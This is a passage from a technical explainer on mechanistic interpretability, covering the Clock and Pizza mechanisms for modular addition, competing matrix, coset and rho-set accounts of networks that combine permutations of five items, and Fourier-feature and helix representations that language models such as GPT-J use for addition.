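The Pizza network also contains a fainter companion for each circle, at twice the frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of a circle almost coincide on its companion. The average of the points for a and b on the companion circle already lies at the angle w_k(a+b), up to a sign, so the angle needs no doubling. Removing all the companions from the finished network lowers accuracy only to 99.7%. They mattered more early in training, and the paper conjectures that weight decay later made them mostly redundant.

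### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The formula with absolute values shows that ReLU neurons could double an angle, but trained networks use many more neurons than the formula requires. In one simplified network, *The Clock and the Pizza* found 44 neurons working on a single circle, with coefficients that follow no obvious pattern. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains why such a large group of neurons works.

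A cosine wave with its lower half cut off is no longer a pure wave. It equals a constant plus waves at one, two, four, six and more times the original frequency. The wave at twice the frequency is the one the network needs, and suitable output weights can pick it out. If a neuron has phase δ at its input, its output weight should have phase 2δ. Averaged over all possible phases, everything except the doubled wave cancels:

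$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\delta\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\delta)\,d\delta = \tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so it computes a sum instead of an integral. The sum estimates the area under a curve with rectangles, as students learn to do. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase.

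Take 5 + 4 modulo 7 again, with midpoint angle 231.43 degrees, and eight neurons with phases 0, 45, 90 degrees and so on. The neurons at 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees output 0.112, 0.782, 0.994 and 0.623, and the other four output zero. Multiplying these values by the output weights and by the rectangle width, 2π/8, gives the following scores:

| Candidate c | Sum over eight neurons | Exact integral |
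|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| 6 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| 5 | −0.65 | −0.60 |

The right answer, 2, has the highest score by a wide margin. Sixteen neurons would give it a score of 0.661, within 1% of the exact value of 0.667. The calculation omits the factor of 0.90 for the distance from the centre, which scales all seven scores equally. The version with absolute values is the same eight-neuron sum, because each absolute value combines two neurons whose phases differ by 180 degrees.

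The main network in the paper has 512 neurons, p = 59, and key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Most of its neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency, and their output phase is very nearly twice their input phase. At frequency 12, adjacent phases are on average 0.054 radians apart, with a standard deviation of 0.049. This is only slightly more even than random placement, although the paper calls it roughly uniform. The neurons can still approximate the integral with uneven spacing, as long as they leave no large gaps and the weights adjust the widths of the rectangles.

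Across all inputs, the sums differ from the integrals by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. The paper also proves a limit on the error without running the network on any input. The curve never changes by more than 2 units per radian, so at any point a rectangle can differ from the curve by at most twice that point's distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases across the rectangles, and allowing for output phases that aren't exactly doubled, gives limits of 48% to 70%.

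These limits are more than nine times the actual errors because they don't account for errors cancelling between rectangles. They also can't guarantee correct answers, because with 59 candidates and one frequency, the right answer scores only about 0.6% higher than the closest alternatives. But any limit below 100% is informative, since guessing that the integral is zero would give a 100% error. Calculating the limits also takes time proportional to the number of weights rather than the number of possible inputs.

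Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 networks, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the key frequencies.

### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* proposes two measures for identifying a network's mechanism. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. A Pizza network uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the responses should be identical. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one number depends on the value of the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for a Pizza network, where the difference largely determines the score.

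| Measure | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

By these measures, networks tend to be Pizzas when attention is close to uniform and Clocks when attention is free to vary. Wider neuron layers make Pizzas more likely, and the paper found one Pizza in a very wide network with ordinary attention. Many networks fit neither description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers had cleanly circular embeddings, compared with about a tenth or fewer of those with two to four layers.

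Fitting a formula to the scores is a less reliable test, because a fit of 80% doesn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the Clock formulas explain 81% of the variance in Pizza scores, and vice versa. This figure follows from the extra factor in the Pizza formula, |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|. Over all differences a−b, the factor has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of ½, so the shared variance is (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or about 81%.

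Even a much better fit can mislead, as with the Clock formula's 98% fit to the main network of *Modular addition without black-boxes*. The Pizza formula explains only 86% of the variance there, although attention is uniform and the neurons double angles. The explanation is that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12 |x| + \tfrac12 x.$$

Alone, the |x| half's contribution fits the Pizza formula at 99% and the Clock formula at 85%. The plain x half can't double an angle, but most neurons also carry a weak wave at twice their main frequency, and the plain x half passes this wave on, just like the companion circles. This adds a multiple of −cos(w_k(a−b)) to the Pizza factor, which raises the scores of nearly opposite pairs and lowers those of nearly equal ones. With a multiple of one quarter, the factor would range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of 0 to 1. The scores then look more like a Clock's, even though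 the layer doubles the angle as a Pizza does.

To check whether networks trained with different learning rules had all learned the same method, Sager and colleagues used two tests that distinguish artificial Clock scores from artificial Pizza scores. The first test adds the Pizza formula to a Clock fit. This raises the explained variance by 0.19 for artificial Pizza scores, but by at most 0.0012 for the networks they first tested, about as much as for pure noise. The second test measures distance irrelevance, which was above 0.97 in all their networks.

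This is good evidence against the plain Pizza mechanism, but weaker evidence for the Clock. The Clock formulas explain only 42% to 90% of the variance, depending on the learning rule. Distance irrelevance is also high if the scores vary for reasons unrelated to either formula. But in the two kinds of network where the researchers checked, the fitted Clock formulas alone gave the correct answer to every unseen question.

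### One mechanism or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that these mechanisms are versions of one approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, for example, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately. The sum leaves remainder 1 modulo 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13. The sum also leaves remainder 4 modulo 5, and the only one of those numbers that does the same is 4.

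A prime modulus can't be split up this way, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 favours 2 and its neighbours on that circle, 1 and 3. Frequency 2 favours 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 favours 2, 0 and 4. Again, only 2 is in all three lists. The paper calls such a list an approximate coset, where a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder. It proves that a ReLU neuron with a single frequency is active only on sets of this kind.

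The paper's logarithmic rule for the number of frequencies roughly fits trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain neuron layers, whether or not the modulus is prime. Networks like Gromov's, with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, are an exception because they use every frequency. The account explains well why a few circles are enough, but it deliberately leaves out how the neurons combine the two inputs, so it can't predict which pairs will be difficult for a network. The lists are only an analogy for the final step, because the network adds up graded scores and never rules out a candidate.

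Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim about the mechanism. They assume each neuron's input is cos(θ+δ₁) + cos(φ+δ₂), as in Gromov's network. If δ₁ equals δ₂ in every neuron, all neurons at a given frequency depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, and plotting their inputs for all pairs gives a disc. If the phases are independent, the two angles remain separate and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Under these assumptions, the neurons never receive a finished Clock rotation.

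Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined networks published with *The Clock and the Pizza* and found the disc in both the Clock and the Pizza. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in each case. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced the torus. The researchers conclude that uniform and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm, and that the Clock as *The Clock and the Pizza* describes it does not arise naturally.

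This contradicts the view that attention in a Clock network multiplies the inputs before they reach the neurons. It conflicts less with Nanda and colleagues, who found the finished rotation only after the neuron layer. Attention does compute products for two of their five frequencies, which doesn't fit a pure disc, but they studied a different network with a different prime.

The same disc at the input can still lead to different scores. Gromov's squaring neurons show how much the phases matter. With independent phases, the scores follow the Clock formula. If δ₁ equals δ₂ in every neuron, two of the unwanted terms no longer cancel, and the total becomes

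$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is a Pizza score with its factor squared. This also suggests why Sager and colleagues found no Pizzas, since their networks receive the two numbers side by side and can give each its own phase. For a network with the disc, the neurons' extra waves can make the scores more Clock-like, as in *Modular addition without black-boxes*.

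The accounts agree that the network represents numbers as points on circles, that most neurons each work at a single frequency, and that the network adds up evidence across frequencies. They disagree about where the multiplication happens and how different two mechanisms must be to count as separate algorithms. A single mechanistic account would still have to explain why accuracy with one circle depends on the difference between the inputs in the published Pizza network but not in the published Clock network.

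## Combining permutations: matrices, subgroups and a dispute over one network

Modular addition is a special case of combining the elements of a group. Three teams trained the same small network on a harder case, combining reorderings of five items. One team concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Another found almost no sign of matrix multiplication and concluded that the network sorts the reorderings into classes. The third team later found structure in the weights that accounts for both sets of findings.

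### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

Five items can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order is a permutation. A permutation can also be used to rearrange another. The combination ab is found by reading the entries of b in the order that a gives. If a is 3 1 2 5 4 and b is 2 4 5 1 3, then ab lists the third, first, second, fifth and fourth entries of b, which gives 5 2 4 3 1. Combining them the other way round gives 1 5 4 3 2, so the order of the inputs matters, unlike in addition.

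A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. When three or more elements are combined in a given order, the result must be the same however they are bracketed. One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The 120 permutations form the group S5, whose identity is 1 2 3 4 5. The numbers 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 also form a group, with 0 as the identity.

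A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that have item 1 in first place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another of the 24. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same element produces a coset. Multiplying these 24 on the right by a permutation that starts with 3 gives the 24 permutations that start with 3. The cosets formed this way divide S5 into five equal parts, according to which item comes first. Multiplying on the left instead groups the permutations by the position of item 1.

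Another subgroup contains the 60 even permutations, which take an even number of swaps to produce from 1 2 3 4 5. Different sequences of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are all even or all odd. The 60 odd permutations form the only other coset. Two even permutations or two odd ones combine into an even one, and one of each gives an odd one, as when adding even and odd numbers.

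### Permutations as matrices

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The sign representation uses 1 × 1 matrices, +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. If three items label the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes.

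The obvious way to represent a permutation of five items is a 5 × 5 matrix that reorders a list of five numbers. This representation contains a smaller one, because reordering never changes a list of five equal numbers. Splitting off that part leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. This can't be split further, so it is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. S5 has seven irreps, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

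The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the 5 × 5 matrices, the trace is the number of items that stay in place. The character in the standard representation is one less: 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap and −1 for a permutation that moves every item. In any representation, no element has a larger character than the identity.

### The shared network

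The network receives two permutations as one-hot vectors with 120 entries each. It has separate embeddings for the left and right inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and no attention. Nothing nonlinear happens before the neurons, so the earlier weights reduce to one number per neuron for each possible input:

$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(a) + r_i(b)\big).$$

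An explanation has to account for three lists of 120 numbers per neuron: the left weights l, the right weights r and the output weights u. Some versions of the network also add a fixed bias to each answer. The researchers trained the networks on 40% of the 14,400 possible input pairs. These networks show grokking.

### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network computes with the matrices of one or more irreps. Write ρ(a) for the matrix of a. The embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights compute

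$$\mathrm{logit}(c) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the trace is as large as possible. As in the Clock, this last step needs only a weighted sum.

The Clock is the special case for modular addition. At frequency k, the matrix of a rotates the plane by the angle w_k a:

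$$\rho_k(a) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos w_k a & -\sin w_k a \\ \sin w_k a & \cos w_k a \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrices of a and b produces the angle-addition identities, and the trace for candidate c is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock's score. Each frequency is a different irrep. The trigonometric method is thus one instance of an algorithm that works for every finite group. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier literature containing the general algorithm.

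People thought of the algorithm before anyone found it in a network. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a conversation with Joe Benton and Sam Marks led to the project, and Marks contributed the core of the algorithm. Unlike with the Clock, the researchers therefore knew what to look for, which makes it easier to mistake a partial match for a complete one.

The match is good in several respects. In the main network, the characters of the sign and standard representations explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation lowers the loss by 70%. The embeddings lie almost entirely along 17 directions, 16 for the entries of the standard representation's matrices and one for the sign.

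Ablations also support this account. Removing the part of the neurons' output that corresponds to the standard matrix of ab raises the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 120 answers (4.79). Removing the parts that depend on a or b alone makes no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in two kinds of network on seven different groups, although the irreps used varied from run to run.

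Other results are less convincing. The 84.8% comes from one network, and three other S5 networks of this design scored between 39% and 60% on the same measure. Most of the variance in the neurons that handle the standard representation comes from a or b separately, and only about 11% from ab. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons do the multiplication only for the sign representation, where every factor is +1 or −1. For larger matrices, they expected something similar and attributed the unexplained variance to the limits of a single ReLU layer.

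### Neurons that respond to cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and another 100 on the permutations of six items. Each neuron's left and right weights took only a few distinct values, and all members of a coset shared the same value. S5 has 156 subgroups, so they could try every subgroup for every neuron. For more than 99% of the neurons, the cosets of some subgroup accounted for part of the variation in the weights, and in most cases for practically all of it. Chughtai and colleagues had also seen cosets form clusters in a plot of the embeddings, but couldn't tell whether this meant anything.

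The simplest neurons deal with even and odd permutations. In one of them, an even permutation contributes +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and an odd one contributes the opposite:

| Left input | Right input | Sum | Neuron's output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |

If this neuron fires, the product is certainly odd. If it doesn't fire, the product may be even or odd, because the cut-off at zero also gives an output of zero in the remaining odd case. A neuron with the signs reversed fires in that case. Every network had at least two neurons for distinguishing even from odd.

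Most neurons use other subgroups. One of the examples in the paper amounts to the question "Is item 5 in first place?". The product ab starts with item 5 exactly if the first entry of a gives the place of item 5 in b. The neuron tests this condition with the following values:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, by the first entry of a | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, by the place of item 5 in b | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

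In the earlier example, a starts with 3 and b has item 5 in third place, so the values add up to 0, and ab does start with 5. In the reverse order, b starts with 2 and a has item 5 in fourth place, so the values add up to 4, the neuron fires, and ba starts with 1.

Of the 25 combinations of left and right values, five have a sum of zero, ten have a positive sum and ten have a negative sum. The neuron therefore fires only if item 5 is not in first place, and a partner neuron with reversed signs fires for the ten negative sums. The output weights are lower for candidates that start with 5, so firing favours the other candidates. The answers to the 25 questions of the form "Is item i in place j?" together identify the permutation.

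To test the account, Stander and colleagues first removed all neurons that showed no concentration on cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the others. They then altered the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts:

- Left and right weights refer to different kinds of cosets, so exchanging the two embeddings should ruin the network. Mean accuracy fell to 1%.
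- Reversing the signs on one side should stop the values from cancelling, while reversing both sides should do no harm. Accuracy was 0% and 100% respectively.
- Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should make every neuron a complete test on its own. The mean loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.
- The sums need to be zero in the right cases, so an upward shift should do more damage than a downward one. Noise with a mean of +1 reduced accuracy to 88%, and noise with a mean of −1 only to 98%.

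Stander and colleagues concluded that the networks don't implement the matrix algorithm. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except with the 1 × 1 matrices of the sign representation. The logits correlate with characters, but the researchers proved that such a correlation also arises if the network counts the cosets that ab and c share. The matrix account also doesn't explain why a neuron's weights should be constant on cosets. The researchers wrote that even in this simple setting, it is very hard to do interpretability research and be confident in the conclusions.

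### Five vectors that the matrices only shuffle

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, confirmed both teams' observations about individual neurons. Each neuron's weights come from a single irrep and are constant on cosets. But neither observation explains how the neurons together produce the correct answer. The matrix account treats the multiplication as a black box. The coset account requires the left and right values to cancel in the correct cases, but many sets of values do that, including some that also almost cancel in the wrong cases.

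Both teams had overlooked the vectors from which the weights are built. For four items, the relevant irrep consists of the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron. Each of these matrices maps corners to corners, so it only shuffles the four vectors that point from the centre to the corners. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. They recovered the tetrahedron directly from the weights of a network trained on S4, the permutations of four items. For the standard representation of S5, the ρ-set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

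Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, p and q, and a direction v. Up to scaling, its weights are

$$l(a) = p^\top\rho(a)\,v, \qquad r(b) = -v^\top\rho(b)\,q, \qquad u(c) = -p^\top\rho(c)\,q.$$

The circuit needs one neuron for every pair of vectors, or 25 for the standard representation, though a pair can be split among several neurons. The direction v must be the same throughout.

For the standard representation, the 25 pairs of vectors correspond to the 25 questions "Is item i in place j?", and the shared direction means that all the neurons use the same five values. Call these v₁ to v₅, and suppose they are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, as in the neuron above. The neuron for item i and place j takes the value indexed by the entry in place j of a, subtracts the value indexed by the place of item i in b, and replaces a negative result with zero.

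The neuron for item i and place j has an output weight of −4/5 for candidates that put item i in place j and +1/5 for all others. The outputs of the 25 neurons always add up to 40, so a candidate's score is 40/5 = 8 minus the outputs of the five neurons that match its placements. For the right answer, those five outputs are all zero, so the score is 8.

A wrong answer always loses points. Its five differences add up to zero, because the values on both sides are the same five numbers in a different order. Since the differences aren't all zero, at least one is positive, and the neuron for that item and place fires. In the example, the right answer, 5 2 4 3 1, scores 8, while 5 2 4 1 3 scores 6 and 2 5 4 3 1 scores 4. If a single neuron doesn't fire, its difference could be zero or negative, but the full set of neurons still identifies the right answer without a reversed partner for each one.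 The argument fails if different neurons use different values.

In this circuit, unlike in the Pizza, the right answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs.

The calculation also suggests why the characters explained so little of the variance in some networks. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the character of the standard representation would explain only about 53% of the variance in the scores, even though the circuit always gives the right answer. Some of the variance that Chughtai and colleagues attributed to the limits of ReLU neurons may therefore come from the mechanism itself.

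The vectors also explain why networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than the other irrep with 4 × 4 matrices, a puzzle the matrix account left open. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 of the 128 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

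### Interventions and guarantees

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only 0, so the network can't be using cosets in the way the coset account describes. The interventions still had the same effects. Reversing the signs on one side reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing them on both sides did not reduce it. Noise with a mean of +1 reduced accuracy to 50%, compared with 83% for a mean of −1.

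Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value again lowered the loss, from 0.071 to 0.0045. In the ρ-set circuit, the x/2 term of each ReLU cancels across the neurons and only the |x|/2 term remains, so the change roughly doubles every score. When the correct answer already has the highest score, this raises its probability.

These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is only weak evidence for it, because networks with a different mechanism also pass. The lower loss with absolute values is also no longer evidence against the matrix account.

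For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues (2024) had previously applied to a network that finds the largest of four numbers. Jason Gross co-wrote both papers. Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of its mechanism. If researchers understand the mechanism, they should be able to guarantee a level of accuracy with less computation.

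The proof for a trained S5 network compares the network with an idealised version that follows the ρ-set formulas exactly. In the idealised version, the right answer outscores the next-best answer by the same margin for every pair of permutations, so a single run settles all 14,400 cases. A program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever this limit is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right. The guarantee is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks everything against the actual weights, though a poor explanation produces a weaker guarantee.

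Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and obtained these results:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% |
| Cosets | 0% |

The proof with ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. The time saved is trivial for a group of this size, but the work grows with the square of the number of elements for the proof and with the cube for checking every pair. The 0.75 seconds don't include the automated search that finds the explanation. The most fragile step in that search is sorting the neurons' vectors into clusters, so the researchers ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation that gave the highest guarantee.

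The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. The 45 networks that don't fit the account added almost nothing to the mean, since 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%. In some of these networks, the neurons don't share one direction. Others lack neurons for some pairs of vectors, and may approximate the missing sum the way neurons approximate an integral in modular addition. These networks also answer correctly, so they must use a method the account doesn't cover.

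The researchers found the misfits by examining networks with poor guarantees, so the 91.7% figure is somewhat flattering. But the defects are visible in the weights, and networks without a shared direction also tend to have larger weights and a higher loss. The account covered a smaller share of networks for other groups, 52% on S4 and only 22% on the group of even permutations of five items.

The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks. The account doesn't specify how the values on different cosets are related, so the proof has to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. The result shows that nobody has yet turned the coset account into a guarantee, although its observations about the neurons are correct.

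### The same weights in two descriptions

Chughtai and colleagues wrote that their algorithm seems overly complex at first glance and requires advanced mathematics to understand. They took it as evidence that the functions natural to humans and to networks are "fundamentally different". Yet the coset description of the same kind of network consists largely of questions anyone can understand, such as "Is item 5 in first place?" So how alien a mechanism seems depends partly on how researchers choose to describe it.

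For the standard representation, the two descriptions are closer than they appear. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of items that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, minus one. An item stays in place exactly where ab and c agree, so the formula with 4 × 4 matrices counts the places where the candidate c matches the product ab, then subtracts one. If the product is 5 2 4 3 1, the candidate 5 2 4 1 3 matches it in three places and scores 2. The right answer scores 4.

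The method is unintuitive even though its description is readable. A person would combine two permutations by reading off one entry after another, as in the first example. Hardly anyone would think of giving all 120 candidates the same score and then deducting points using five arbitrary values.

Some cosets are also much harder to describe than others. The neuron that first drew Stander and colleagues' attention to cosets uses a subgroup of 20 permutations, which has six cosets. The five items form ten pairs, and there are six ways to split these pairs into two closed rings that each pass through all five items. Each permutation turns a given split into one of the six, and permutations that produce the same split belong to the same coset. This description is as exact as asking which item comes first, but far less obvious. Addition modulo a prime can't be redescribed in this way, because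 its only subgroups are the trivial ones.

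## Trigonometric addition in language models

Unlike modular addition, ordinary addition does not wrap round. The sum of 58 and 67 is 125, and a method that only tracks positions on a circle of 100 numbers can't distinguish 125 from 25. Language models also learn mostly from ordinary text, where sums are rare. Even so, several of them represent numbers with sines and cosines and depend on these to add. How they get from the two numbers to the sum is less certain.

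### Periods of 2, 5 and 10

The first detailed evidence came from GPT-2-XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained it further on adding numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They applied a Fourier transform to the scores that each layer contributes to the possible answers. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with some much longer ones. A wave of period 2 separates even answers from odd ones, a wave of period 10 favours a particular last digit, and the long waves favour numbers of roughly the right size.

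The model needs both long and short waves to add accurately. Removing the long waves from the neuron layers reduced accuracy to 36%, with wrong answers off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from attention reduced it to 78%, with wrong answers off by less than 6.

The short waves came from GPT-2's earlier training on text. A copy of the model that started from random weights and learned only addition had no such waves and reached 94.44% accuracy. A smaller version of GPT-2 got 54% of answers right when trained from scratch, but 100% in each of five runs when it started with the text-trained model's number embeddings.

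In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took Fourier transforms of the number embeddings of language models and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined. They found the same spikes in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often. Such a count doesn't perform addition, so the spikes are weak evidence about how a model calculates.

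In a stricter test, Fu and colleagues checked whether a simple classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer's embeddings scored 85. Those of an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance after training on the same text, even though their spike at period 10 was larger. That spike shows only that the embeddings of numbers ending in 5, for example, differ on average from those of numbers ending in 6. If embeddings vary much more among numbers with the same last digit, the groups overlap and the classifier fails.

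Fu and colleagues argue that some studies, including Zhou's and that of Nanda and colleagues, inferred too much from spikes. The criticism is fair for the spikes alone, but both teams also removed the relevant frequencies and saw performance collapse, which is much better evidence.

The periods come from the way people write numbers. Models that learned six-digit addition in base 15 developed usable structure at periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the classifiers performed no better than chance.

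### A number as a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models, without further training, on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

The internal values for a number a contain waves, but they also grow steadily along a line as a increases. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in one formula:

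$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The fitted matrix C turns these nine values into the model's own list, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. The formula describes a generalised helix, in which four circles share one line. With only one circle, it would describe an ordinary corkscrew. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's values. Period 100 was strong too, but the researchers chose it partly because people write numbers in base 10.

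The researchers used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relies on this structure. With 58 + 67, for example, copying the list for 58 into a run with a different first number should raise the score of 125. Averaged over 100 such pairs, copying the full list raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. Using the value that the helix formula gives for the first number instead raised it by 7.21.

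For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), a general method that keeps the directions in which the lists vary most. With nine directions, the same number as in the helix, PCA raised the score by 6.13. A polynomial with nine terms managed only 3.09. The next table compares the helix with PCA on other tasks:

| Task | Full list | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
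| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does worse than PCA on the last three tasks. The final task is the most informative because its answer is *a* itself, so the model has nothing to calculate. GPT-J's representation of a number must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

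The evidence is strong for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix from the list did about as much damage as removing the whole list. The comparison with PCA is weaker evidence, because the directions that vary most aren't necessarily the ones the model uses.

### What each circle settles

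The sum 58 + 67 shows how the parts of the helix could work together. As in the Clock, adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Two numbers from 0 to 99 add up to between 0 and 198, so there are 199 possible answers at the start:

| Period | Angle of 58 | Angle of 67 | Combined angle | Conclusion | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd | 99 |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 0° | Multiple of 5 | 40 |
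| 10 | 288° | 252° | 180° | Ends in 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 208.8° | 241.2° | 90° | 25 or 125 | 2 |

None of the four circles can distinguish 25 from 125, because the two numbers differ by 100, which is a whole number of turns on each circle. The line has to distinguish them, and it only needs to be precise enough to place the answer nearer to 125 than to 25.

By itself, the circle of period 100 is as fragile as a single frequency in the Clock, because an error of more than 1.8 degrees would give the wrong answer. If the circle of period 10 has determined the last digit, the remaining candidates on the circle of period 100 are 36 degrees apart, so the angle can be off by almost 18 degrees without changing the answer.

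Suppose each circle scores the candidates with the Clock's cosine formula, and all four count equally:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 115 and 135 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 123 and 127 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 124 and 126 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |

Apart from 25, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 10 away from the right answer, while its immediate neighbours score far lower. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

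Forgetting to carry when adding in columns also gives an answer that is 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore checked whether the answers that were 10 too low came mainly from sums that need a carry, and found no significant tendency. Zhou and colleagues had earlier noted that the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights are not public, were all multiples of 10. They took this as a hint of Fourier features, but forgotten carries would produce the same errors.

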